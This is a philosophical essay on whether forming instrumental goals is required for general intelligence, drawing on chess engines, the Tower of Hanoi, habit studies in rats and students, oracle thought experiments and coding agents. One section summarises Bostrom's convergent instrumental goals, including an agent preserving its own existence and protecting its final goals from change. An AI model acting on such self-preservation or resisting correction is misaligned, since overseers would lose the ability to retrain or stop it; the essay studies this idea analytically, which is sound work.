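# Instrumental goals and the human standard for general intelligence

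## The argument and its terms

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of tasks and situations. Humans are the usual example, so people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) tend to judge machines by comparing them with humans. One line of argument is based on a single human ability. When something blocks people from getting what they want, they work out an intermediate goal that nobody gave them and pursue it first.

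Suppose a woman has to hand in a form at city hall before it closes at five, and her bus does not come. She remembers the bicycle in the cellar, finds its tyre flat, and asks a neighbour for a pump. Getting the pump is an instrumental goal: nobody told her to do it, and she wants the pump only so that she can deliver the form. If the neighbour is out, she will think of something else. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could give up a piece to reach a stronger position later, which is a little like borrowing the pump, but it could do nothing outside chess. Even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

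Whether this difference gives us a test of general intelligence depends on an argument with several steps, and we need to define its terms first.

### Terms

An agent is anything that acts to bring about a state of affairs, and that state of affairs is its goal. An agent can be a person, an animal or, in a loose sense, a computer program. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake or accepts from someone else. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. For the woman on her way to city hall, handing in the form is the final goal that afternoon, and getting the pump is an instrumental one. A setting is a kind of situation with its own objects, rules and possible actions, such as a chess game, a kitchen or a foreign railway station.

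Narrow intelligence is limited to a fixed set of tasks, but it can be very good at them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Ray Kurzweil's 2005 definition of narrow AI, which describes it as performing a specific function "at human levels or better". A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) gives a practical sign of narrowness: if the context or the specification of the task changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram the system before it works as well again. Goertzel describes a generally intelligent system as one that handles problems quite unlike those its makers foresaw and applies what it learned on one problem to the next. Generality is a matter of degree, and Goertzel thinks that no real system will ever be general without limit. There is still disagreement about which competence counts and how many settings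 it must cover.

Researchers measured machines against humans before they distinguished narrow from general AI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he cannot see, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The questions could come from almost any field of human activity (his own samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem), so the game already rewarded breadth. By the late 1990s much of the field was working on single tasks such as chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt their colleagues had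 lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about such machines. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and it unfairly implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the phrase spread after the book came out in 2005. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used it in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, told Scientific American that the name was "a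 pejorative" for people with more limited aims.

AGI is an artificial system that has general intelligence, but people agree on little beyond that. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* warns that no universally accepted test exists, and rival definitions range from matching human cognition to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, the definition in OpenAI's charter. The term also has financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, a claim that a panel of experts must then verify.

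Most of the present debate concerns large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They don't fit well into the old contrast between narrow and general AI. A single model writes verse, drafts contracts and corrects computer code, a wider range than "narrow" meant in 2005. Goertzel, writing about the models of mid-2023, proposed calling them "closed-scope". Their range was broader than any one person's, but he thought it was limited to what the examples on the Internet covered.

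An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as running programs or looking things up, whereas a plain chatbot only returns an answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades agents by generality, their ability to operate across different contexts and tasks. The top grade goes to an agent that can carry out every cognitive task that humans can, in all domains, so this scale also uses humans as the standard.

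A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another and with people. The human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that bears directly on goals. It consists of small, interactive, turn-based environments, and the player is given no instructions or stated objective. The player has to explore, learn how the environment works, and work out what the goal is.

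### The argument in five steps

The argument is a reconstruction. Its steps appear separately in the work of different writers, and the reconstruction supplies their order and the links between them.

1. General intelligence requires forming instrumental goals in many kinds of setting.
2. Humans form instrumental goals in many kinds of setting.
3. Nothing else known does so as widely, so human performance is the standard.
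4. Today's best AI, as of October 2026, falls short of that standard.
5. So a system that only equals today's best AI is not generally intelligent.

The published definition closest to step 1 is in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which defines AGI as an artificial model that can, within any environment, decide on the best action toward its goal and also create sub-goals for reaching that goal in the long term. The definition lists the two abilities separately because the action that looks best now may turn out worse later. It covers any environment, while step 1 requires only many. A better-known definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and does not mention sub-goals. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists it beside a stricter one from Roli and colleagues, who hold that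 a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Step 1 allows someone else to set the final goal, provided that the agent finds the way to it.

The geographical spread of humans is one sort of evidence for step 2. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that humans spread from the African savannah to deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, and credits their general cognitive abilities with the clothing, shelter, farming and navigation that this required. People build boats as a means to something else, so every boat is evidence that somebody had an instrumental goal. Step 3 rests on the idea that humans are, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts it, "the only existing example of general intelligence", and are therefore the standard for measuring it.

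Opponents of steps 4 and 5 say it is already settled that present AI has general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued for this view in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Daily Nous summarises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

The conclusion follows only if step 3 is read strictly. The human standard is the rule that a system counts as generally intelligent if it performs about as well as humans do. That rule alone leaves open the possibility that systems doing worse than humans are generally intelligent on other grounds, so the argument needs "only if" as well to reach step 5. Step 1 specifies that a system has to match humans in forming instrumental goals across settings, whatever else it does well or badly. A robot that drops the laundry can still pass this test, but it fails if it cannot work out what to do about the laundry on the floor. Step 5 applies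 only to a particular date because step 4 does. For the best systems of another year, step 4 would be a different claim and would need to be checked again.

### Which steps are matters of fact

Steps 2 and 4 are factual claims, so assessing them requires evidence. Researchers can observe whether humans form instrumental goals in many settings, in a laboratory or in the Arctic. To test whether the best AI of October 2026 does so less widely, they can give AI systems and people the same unfamiliar tasks and compare the results. The evidence may be hard to collect, and people will disagree over methods.

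Step 1 is conceptual. Imagine a system that answers any question in any field but never adopts an intermediate goal. Two people could agree about everything it does and still disagree over whether to call it generally intelligent. Further testing would not help them, and they would have to argue about what the term is for and which cases it should cover.

Step 3 combines a factual claim with a choice of standard. The claim is that nothing else known forms instrumental goals as widely as humans do. A surprising enough discovery about chimpanzees or crows would refute it. Even if the claim is true, one could set the standard below or above human performance, or set none. There are practical reasons to choose the human level. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Goertzel says that human-level AGI gives researchers a more concrete target and makes systems easier to evaluate and compare. However,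 *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. Anyone who adopts the standard must also specify which humans it refers to, and which part of what they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, focuses on the instrumental performance of human intelligence, meaning what it gets done. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) replies that AI research could have other aims.

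One can accept step 2 without accepting step 3, or the reverse, even though both steps rank humans highest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something very close to step 2. They say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with humans by almost any plausible measure. But they reject the human standard. They find no principled reason why a generally intelligent system must succeed at the tasks and in the environments that humans favour, which are a small part of all those an agent could face. They ask why apes aren't the standard instead. *General intelligence*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, reaches a similar position by a different argument. It treats the extraordinary variety of human achievement, compared with that of other animals, as what needs explaining. But it warns against assuming that the ability to work on a very wide variety of problems always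 comes with a roughly human level of performance, since minds of a very different design might have one without the other.

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He considered this a very strong objection to the imitation game, but set it aside because it wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well. That is a fair answer for machines that pass, but the objection remains very strong for machines that fail, which are the subject of Step 5.

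One can also keep the human standard and doubt step 2. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. It cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who wants a measure of human-like general intelligence yet calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense", and it finds this contradictory. But someone might think that people form instrumental goals only in settings similar to those they know, and still want machines to match people because the work they have in mind is work that people now do. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is a human standard of this kind, and it does not depend on how widely humans form goals. Someone who holds this view cannot comfortably keep step 1 as well, because humans would then be the standard for general intelligence without having it themselves.

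## What it is to form an instrumental goal

When the woman on her way to city hall left her flat, she had no thought of a bicycle pump. She came to want one because of a flat tyre, and she would have stopped wanting it if the bus had turned up after all. Those facts contain most of a definition. An agent forms an instrumental goal when it takes up an intermediate goal on these conditions:

- nobody supplied the goal for the occasion;
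- the agent adopts it because it believes that reaching it will help with a further goal it already has;
- the agent drops it on learning that the further goal has lapsed, or that some other means is clearly better.

The belief may be false. The woman who rings the bell has formed an instrumental goal even if the neighbour gave the pump away last year. In a machine, the "belief" is whatever part of the system connects the means with the end, such as a stored rule about an action's effects.

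Philosophers have a related idea called means-end coherence, which requires someone who intends an end, and knows that a certain step is necessary for it, to intend that step too. Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Bratman, explains that without the step, the attempt will fail. The definition above is wider because it only requires the step to be useful. The pump was useful but not necessary, since a taxi would also have worked.

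The condition about dropping goals has a precedent in computer science. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) specifies how committed an agent is to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can give it up. An agent that could never give up the pump would no longer be treating it as a means.

### Telling goals from habits

A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing to get the food, or it may be pressing because the lever is there and pressing has become automatic. Adams and Dickinson devised a test to distinguish these possibilities, now known as outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain how it works in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

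The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. Withholding the pellets prevents the rat from learning during the test that pressing brings something it no longer likes. It can therefore adjust only by combining its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new distaste for them. If the sight of the lever merely triggers the movement, the distaste should not affect how much the rat presses.

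After moderate training, rats pressed less for the devalued food than for food they still wanted. After extensive training, they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The usual interpretation is that the same movement began as a means to an end and became a habit. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies the action stayed sensitive to the reward's value even after long training.

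Human versions follow the same plan. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions that led to two different foods, then ate one of the foods until they would eat no more of it. Afterwards they chose the action for that food less often, even though neither action now produced food. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* used chocolate milk and tomato juice as rewards.

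In one experiment by de Wit and colleagues, students learned to press a left or right foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Anyone who had been pressing to avoid shocks now had no reason to respond to that wrist's signal. One group had practised each signal twice and the other 33 times, but the extra practice did not make the pressing more habitual. Extensive training did not produce stronger habits in the other four experiments either. Two of those tried to repeat the only published study to have found this effect in humans, in which Tricomi and colleagues compared one day of training with three.

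Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the apparent habits in such studies were often not habits, since people who are full may keep working for a snack to take some home. So they had 107 students earn gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Again the amount of training made no significant difference. Most students (71 of the 107) changed their behaviour sharply. The rest changed less and tended to rate the devalued prize as less unpleasant, so some of them may have misunderstood the announcement. The correlation is modest (0.32) and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it means that someone who keeps responding may still be acting for a goal.

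None of this proves that people lack habits. Three days is a short time to build one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also cite experiments in which people fell back on trained responses when they had to answer very fast, but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe a companion test in which the reward stays attractive but responding now prevents it. Together, the two tests examine whether the agent believes that the means leads to the end, and whether it is ready to stop when the end loses its value. They do not show whether the agent found the means for itself, because the experimenters trained the rats on the lever and told the students which pedal cancelled which shock.

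### Finding the missing step

The best-known account of how people find a means that nobody taught them is means-ends analysis. *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed it in the late 1950s and 1960s while building a computer program, the General Problem Solver. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, says it seems to be the premier human method of solving problems. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an action that would remove it. If something prevents the action, removing that obstacle becomes the next goal, and the solver treats it in the same way.

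Psychologists like to illustrate this with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Three disks of different sizes are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 27 possible arrangements.

The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the large disk is on the left and belongs on the right. Moving it there would remove the difference, but the other two disks lie on top of it. The middle disk has to move to the centre, because the right peg must be empty for the large disk. The small disk lies on the middle one, so it must move first, and it must go to the right to keep the centre free. Nothing lies on the small disk, so the player can move it now.

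The player moves the small disk to the right peg and the middle disk to the centre. Now the large disk is free, but the small disk is on the right peg, where the large one should go. Getting it out of the way is a new subgoal, so the player puts it on top of the middle disk. The large disk then moves to the right. The middle disk has to go there too, but the small disk is on top of it again. The player moves the small disk to the left, the middle disk to the right, and the small disk to the right, which makes seven moves in all.

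Getting the middle disk to the centre fully meets the definition of an instrumental goal. It is not in the rules of the game. The player adopts it because it frees the large disk, and abandons it once the large disk has moved.

Forming such goals takes effort. Anderson reports that the time people need for a move in this puzzle is strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they have to set before it. People are also very reluctant to make moves that take them further from the goal, even temporarily. The third move above is such a move, since it takes the small disk off the peg where it must end up.

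The reasoning that led from the form to the pump follows a pattern that Newell and Simon also found in daily life. In an example that Anderson quotes, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his situation and his goal is distance. His car could cover it, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

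But a correct solution is weak evidence that someone set subgoals. Suppose a player knows nothing about the large disk and follows two rules: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it has just left. If this player begins by moving the small disk to the right, the rules force every later move, and the player makes the same seven moves as someone who set subgoals. Goldwater's *Cognitive Modeling* outlines Simon's own analysis of the puzzle, which includes simpler strategies of this kind as well as the one that breaks the problem into parts. Changing the starting position can tell the players apart. From many scattered arrangements of the disks, the two rules never lead to the goal, while a player who reasons back from the large disk proceeds much as before.

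To use means-ends analysis, the solver must also start with a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, and some idea of what each action requires. The rules of the puzzle provide all this, but the woman at the bus stop has to think of the possible actions herself. If it never occurred to her that neighbours own things and lend them, the method would not lead her to the pump. Anderson mentions an argument by the psychologist David Klahr that children are quite capable of means-ends analysis and often fail because they represent the problem badly. If that is right, an agent may fail to form a useful instrumental goal because it understands the setting poorly, even when its reasoning is sound. This matters for any comparison across settings, because an agent may reason equally well in two settings but understand only one.

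### Plans with gaps in them

In the Hanoi puzzle a patient player can work out all seven moves before touching a disk. Most human projects can't be fully worked out in advance. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go.

Someone who decides in March to spend August in Norway may have planned almost none of the details, but her commitment affects her later thinking in two ways. She has problems to solve, such as how to get there and who will feed the cat. She can also turn down an invitation to Spain for the tenth of August without reconsidering the whole summer. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in lecture slides on practical reasoning, say that intentions pose problems for the agent and filter out conflicting intentions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built this filtering into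 a design for an artificial agent with limited time and computing power, whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

On this account, people form instrumental goals throughout a project, whenever they reach a gap in the plan. The goal of finding someone to feed the cat, for example, may not arise until July.

An agent must drop a means for a better one only when she learns of one that is *clearly* better, since a stricter condition would conflict with commitment. If the traveller reconsidered her route every time an airline announced a sale, her plan would save her no thinking. She need not keep looking for better routes, and she may sensibly stay with a slightly worse one because changing it takes time and money. But she would fail the condition if she heard that the ferry had stopped running and still went to the harbour to catch it. The definition leaves open the hard question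 of how much better an alternative must be before she ought to switch.

### Means, ends and starting

People who wonder whether a machine has "goals of its own" may have quite different abilities in mind. One is working out the means to an end that someone else has given. If a passenger asks to be at the airport by six and the taxi driver works out a way round a closed bridge, the driver has formed instrumental goals, even though the passenger chose the destination.

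A retired accountant who decides to learn the cello is goal-setting, because she has chosen a new final goal, though she may have no idea how to pursue it. A night nurse who checks on a patient because the ward has gone too quiet shows self-initiation, since nobody prompted him, but the goal of keeping patients safe came with his job.

Wooldridge and colleagues divide practical reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. This roughly separates setting goals from deriving means, but it leaves out self-initiation. An agent could be good at both kinds of reasoning and still do nothing until someone prompted it.

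The claim that general intelligence requires forming instrumental goals concerns only the taxi driver's ability, while the stricter definition from Roli and colleagues also requires goal-setting. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason to distinguish the two abilities. He defines intelligence, roughly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By that definition, a machine that takes every final goal from its owner could still be extremely intelligent.

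The line between choosing ends and finding means is not perfectly sharp. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal because others will then trust it and offer it better deals. The agent adopted the goal as a means. But if the goal has become final, the agent will keep its promises even when trust no longer brings it anything, so the goal is no longer instrumental.

### Convergent instrumental goals

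Bostrom's paper is better known for claiming that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because they are useful for almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. He calls these goals convergent and discusses five kinds: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and so could one that wants to cure a disease. Bostrom also gives the everyday example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with most of their other goals.

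The instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about the usefulness of certain goals, whereas instrumental goal formation is an ability. Most of the instrumental goals that people form are not convergent. Getting a bicycle pump, for example, does not help someone who wants to calculate pi.

An agent can also pursue a convergent goal without having worked out that it would be useful. Bostrom notes that humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake. Someone who jumps out of the way of a lorry has not usually reasoned that they must survive to complete a long-term project. Similarly, a machine that gathers resources may have worked out that it needs them, or may be following an instruction to gather them.

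Even the convergent goals depend on circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little reason to acquire knowledge of its own. Circumstances can also change, as in Bostrom's example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

His contrast between instrumental and final goals also fits the definition. An agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. That reason does not apply to its instrumental goals, which it will routinely revise when it learns something new.

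### Five test cases

A *thermostat* switches the boiler on when the room is too cold, which reduces the difference between the present state and the target. This is one part of means-ends analysis, but the designer supplied both the target and the only means of reaching it. The thermostat forms no instrumental goals. If the boiler runs out of oil, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and never adopts the goal of ordering more oil.

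The *habitual commuter* is harder to judge. A man has driven to the same office for nine years, and last week the firm moved. If he takes the old exit this morning and is annoyed when he notices, he took it out of habit. Before the move, habit and purpose would both have led him to take that exit, so watching him drive could not show which was responsible. He presumably formed the goal of reaching that exit in his first week, when he studied a map. We therefore have to judge each occasion separately, and for most mornings we have too little evidence to do so.

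A worker following a checklist pursues goals that serve a further end, but someone else wrote them down. Suppose she is cleaning a machine and skips the step "cover the vents" because this model has none. She understands the step's purpose and sees that it doesn't apply here, but she hasn't formed a goal of her own. If she then finds the solvent bottle empty and goes to borrow another from the next workshop, she forms her own goal, because getting more solvent isn't on the list.

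A *chess engine* raises doubt about what counts as having a goal. A typical engine searches possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. A commentator may say that it is trying to win control of the centre. Nobody told it to do that in this game, and it will change course at once if the opponent's reply makes something else better. But the engine may contain only scores for positions, and nothing that corresponds to the aim of controlling the centre. If an instrumental goal has to exist as a separate item, like "get the middle disk to the centre", the engine may have none.

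It seems better not to require a separate item in the head for each instrumental goal. We agree that the woman wants the pump without looking for one. It is enough that she pursues the pump when it would help and stops when it wouldn't, in enough different situations to rule out a fixed routine. By that standard the engine forms instrumental goals, though only in chess. The General Problem Solver formed them decades before Deep Blue, which is why the argument from instrumental goals to general intelligence depends so heavily on the words "in many kinds of setting".

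Finally, suppose a user asks a *coding agent* to get a program running. The program stops with an error because a library (a package of ready-made code) is missing, so the agent installs the library and tries again. This looks like a plain case of deriving a means. It is neither self-initiation nor goal-setting, since the user set the agent to work and chose the final goal.

The doubt concerns the condition that nobody supplied the goal. The agent's language model may have seen thousands of examples in which this error was followed by this installation, and the response might be as automatic as the overtrained rat's. Learning the connection from others does not by itself disqualify the agent, since the woman also learned from someone that pumps fix flat tyres, so the condition covers only what someone supplies *for the occasion*. Rigidity would count against the agent. If the user mentions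 halfway through that the part of the program that needed the library is gone, the agent should stop trying to install it. If the library is no longer available anywhere, the agent should look for a substitute or write the missing function itself. An agent that keeps trying to install the library in both cases has a habit, and one successful installation is not enough to tell which kind of agent it is.

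## Whether general intelligence requires forming goals

A coding agent can work around a missing library on its own, but it does nothing until someone asks it for a program. In their 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks grant that present language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", in a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous. But they say that intelligence does not require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when asked.

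If such an oracle would be generally intelligent and would form no goals of any kind, step 1 of the argument is false. The oracle plainly lacks self-initiation and doesn't choose ends. But step 1 is only about instrumental goals, and it is harder to say whether the oracle lacks those too.

Researchers may mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement of general intelligence, because humans are the only clear example to study. To guard against this, Bakshi (2026) proposes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that a property counts as required only if a system without it would fail to acquire and use competence in some non-trivial class of domains. One can therefore test each ability by imagining its absence, or by studying people who have lost it, and seeing what else is lost.

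### Conner's reply

In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Will Conner, who says repeatedly that he is no expert, finds it "pretty plausible" that any generally intelligent system, biological or not, must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, he thinks, language models are not generally intelligent now and never could be. The claim that they never could be also assumes that nobody could build a language model that forms goals.

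Chen and colleagues support the oracle example by saying that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not constitutive of intelligence, meaning that it is not part of what intelligence is. Conner answers that he claimed only that autonomy is a necessary condition. He is right that these are different claims. Nobody can multiply two 100-digit numbers without keeping track of intermediate results, on paper or in memory, but keeping track is not part of what multiplication is. Autonomy could likewise be necessary for general intelligence without being part of what it is.

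This helps Conner less than it seems to, because the oracle is a counterexample. A single possible system with general intelligence but no autonomy would show that autonomy is not necessary either, so Conner has to deny that the oracle is *generally* intelligent. In discussing another passage, he does complain that Chen and colleagues shift between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". That complaint would succeed against an oracle that could answer questions only about tides, but it is much harder to make against one that can tell anybody how to do anything.

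Conner's phrase "new goals" also covers two kinds of goal. The woman with the flat tyre formed a new goal in a novel situation when she decided to borrow a pump. Someone who moves abroad and discovers that she wants to paint does so too. Conner links his condition to "agency and autonomy", which suggests that he means goals like wanting to paint, but step 1 requires only goals like borrowing a pump.

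### Whether an oracle can plan without subgoals

Suppose someone asks the oracle how to get a grand piano out of a fourth-floor flat by Friday when the stairs are too narrow. It answers that they should hire a crane, have the window frame taken out, and apply today for permission to close the pavement. The questioner didn't mention window frames or permission, so where did these intermediate goals come from?

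In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible typed input, could handle any task done through a keyboard, but people would credit the intelligence to its programmers, not to the table. Such a table could answer the piano question without deriving anything, because its programmers had already derived the answer. This doesn't help Chen and colleagues, because if Maudlin is right, the table isn't intelligent and so can't be an example of intelligence without goals.

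Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe but says that this is beside the point. He is right for his purpose, which is to show that behaviour does not define intelligence. But the table's size matters a good deal if the question is what a system that could actually exist would need.

An oracle could also search, trying one sequence of moves after another until one works. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi is small enough for a program to solve this way, without ever treating freeing the large disk as a goal. But search takes too long on longer problems. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten possible actions at each. That makes 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. If the planner can identify a state that it must pass through halfway, it has two problems of ten steps each, or 20 billion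 sequences in total, and the same computer finishes in 20 seconds.

Finding a good halfway state takes work, and choosing a bad one wastes the whole search. A trained sense of which steps look promising would also shorten the search, perhaps without explicit subgoals. The oracle, like the chess engine, doesn't need a separate item for each subgoal, as long as its plan changes when the situation does. If the oracle is told that roadworks have closed the street, it should drop the crane and the permission from its plan and check whether the piano's legs come off.

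Step 1 is easier to defend if it requires only that a system can *work out* intermediate goals that nobody supplied, whether or not it carries them out. The oracle only describes these goals, and the questioner pursues them, so the oracle forms no goals if forming a goal requires acting on it. But that seems a poor reason to deny it the ability, since a bedridden general who plans a campaign for others to fight has done the intellectual part of the work.

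On this reading, step 1 passes Bakshi's test. An oracle that lost the ability to form goals could still recite facts and repeat others' plans, but it would fail at almost every practical problem that was both long and new. The requirement holds only for systems of feasible size and speed, not for every conceivable system, but the exceptions are lookup tables, which are not intelligent.

### Choosing ends

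In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) explain why their stricter definition of general intelligence requires an AI to identify and refine its own goals. They borrow Herbert Roitblat's list of the features of general intelligence, which includes defining and adjusting one's own goals along with reasoning, learning and common sense. They argue that to choose a goal, an agent must want something, which requires having needs, and must rank that goal above others in the circumstances. They think only organisms can do this. An organism constantly maintains and repairs itself, so things can be good or bad for it, which they think isn't true of an algorithm.

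Their main illustration is improvised repair. Someone with a leaking ceiling wraps a cork in a waxy rag, stuffs it into the hole and tapes it in place. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but nobody could deduce the second use from the first. Roli and colleagues contrast this with an automated planner, a program that takes a starting state and a goal and looks for actions that lead from one to the other. The planner will find the coconut use only if it has stored the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Because nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, they conclude that algorithms cannot improvise and that no system running on algorithms can achieve AGI.

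The leaking ceiling example is about finding means, since the person on the ladder already wants the ceiling dry. If the argument about lists succeeds, it shows that machines will be bad at deriving means in unfamiliar settings. That would support step 4 of the argument, but it would not show whether machines can choose ends. The argument about lists also concerns programs whose makers write down the relevant properties of things beforehand. Roli and colleagues would extend it to every algorithm, but a language model learns facts about corks and engine blocks from text, and we would have to test whether it can improvise with them.

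They link improvising to wanting through relevance, saying that only someone who wants something can tell what matters in a situation. But acting on someone else's goal seems to be enough. An apprentice whom a plumber sends to stop a stranger's leak will notice the cork too. They could reply that the apprentice wants his wages, so the objection needs an example of someone who wants nothing.

A servant could find the means to any goal he is given without ever choosing a final goal himself. If his employer announces that her daughter will marry in June in a chapel without a roof, he borrows a sail from the harbour to cover it, having worked out that the fishermen will lend it if he moves the date past the herring season. If she then tells him to win a lawsuit, he studies law. He has no wishes of his own, but it is difficult to name a kind of problem that he couldn't handle once someone had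 set it. By Bakshi's test, then, general intelligence does not require choosing final goals.

The servant does need part of what Roli and colleagues ask for, the ability to refine a goal. If his employer tells him to make the wedding guests comfortable, he has to decide whether that means keeping two feuding uncles apart, and what to do if that conflicts with the bride's seating plan. A servant who couldn't do this would need such detailed orders that his employer would be doing most of the thinking. So general intelligence seems to require working out what a vague goal involves, which is closer to finding means than to choosing a new goal.

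Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, on the web forum LessWrong, replies that a language model does have such a history, in the gigabytes of numerical settings it learned in training. This is a fair answer to the claim about history, but it doesn't address the claim about wanting, because a system can have a memory without having needs. A later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, again says that organisms set their own intrinsic goals, and denies that any algorithm can fully capture how they pick out what is relevant. Even if all of that is true, it would take a separate argument to show that general intelligence requires goals of that kind, and the example of the servant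 suggests that it doesn't.

Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, comes closer to supplying one. Guan locates intelligence in an agent's motivations and its ability to adapt them, partly because people can succeed without any intelligence. A pupil may solve an equation by blindly following a taught procedure, and a homeowner may get rich because prices rose in the neighbourhood. These are good examples, but the servant is neither lucky nor following a procedure.

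### Starting without being asked

*The Start Button Problem* describes a car factory that is fully automatic except that a human has to press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute out of other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. According to the paper, the machines did not decide to adapt, because they were only executing a program that a person had started.

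That may be the right way to assign responsibility for the car, but it is a strange way to measure intelligence, because the hard part of the work came after someone pressed the button. If an engineer wired the button to an alarm clock, the factory would start every morning without a human prompt, but nobody would say it had become more intelligent. A thermostat also starts a boiler unprompted. The engineer could likewise set a timer to prompt the oracle every hour to check whether anything needs doing.

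Defenders of self-initiation can reply that they never meant the kind a clock has. A night nurse who checks on a patient because the ward is too quiet uses knowledge and judgement to notice that something may be wrong. A system that never notices a problem until somebody describes it depends on other people's intelligence for that part of the job. This is a good point, but noticing can be tested without self-initiation. If the oracle receives sound from the ward, and a clock triggers the question of whether all is well at three in the morning, the oracle's answer will show whether it noticed the silence. Beyond noticing, self-initiation adds only the act of starting the check, which a clock can do.

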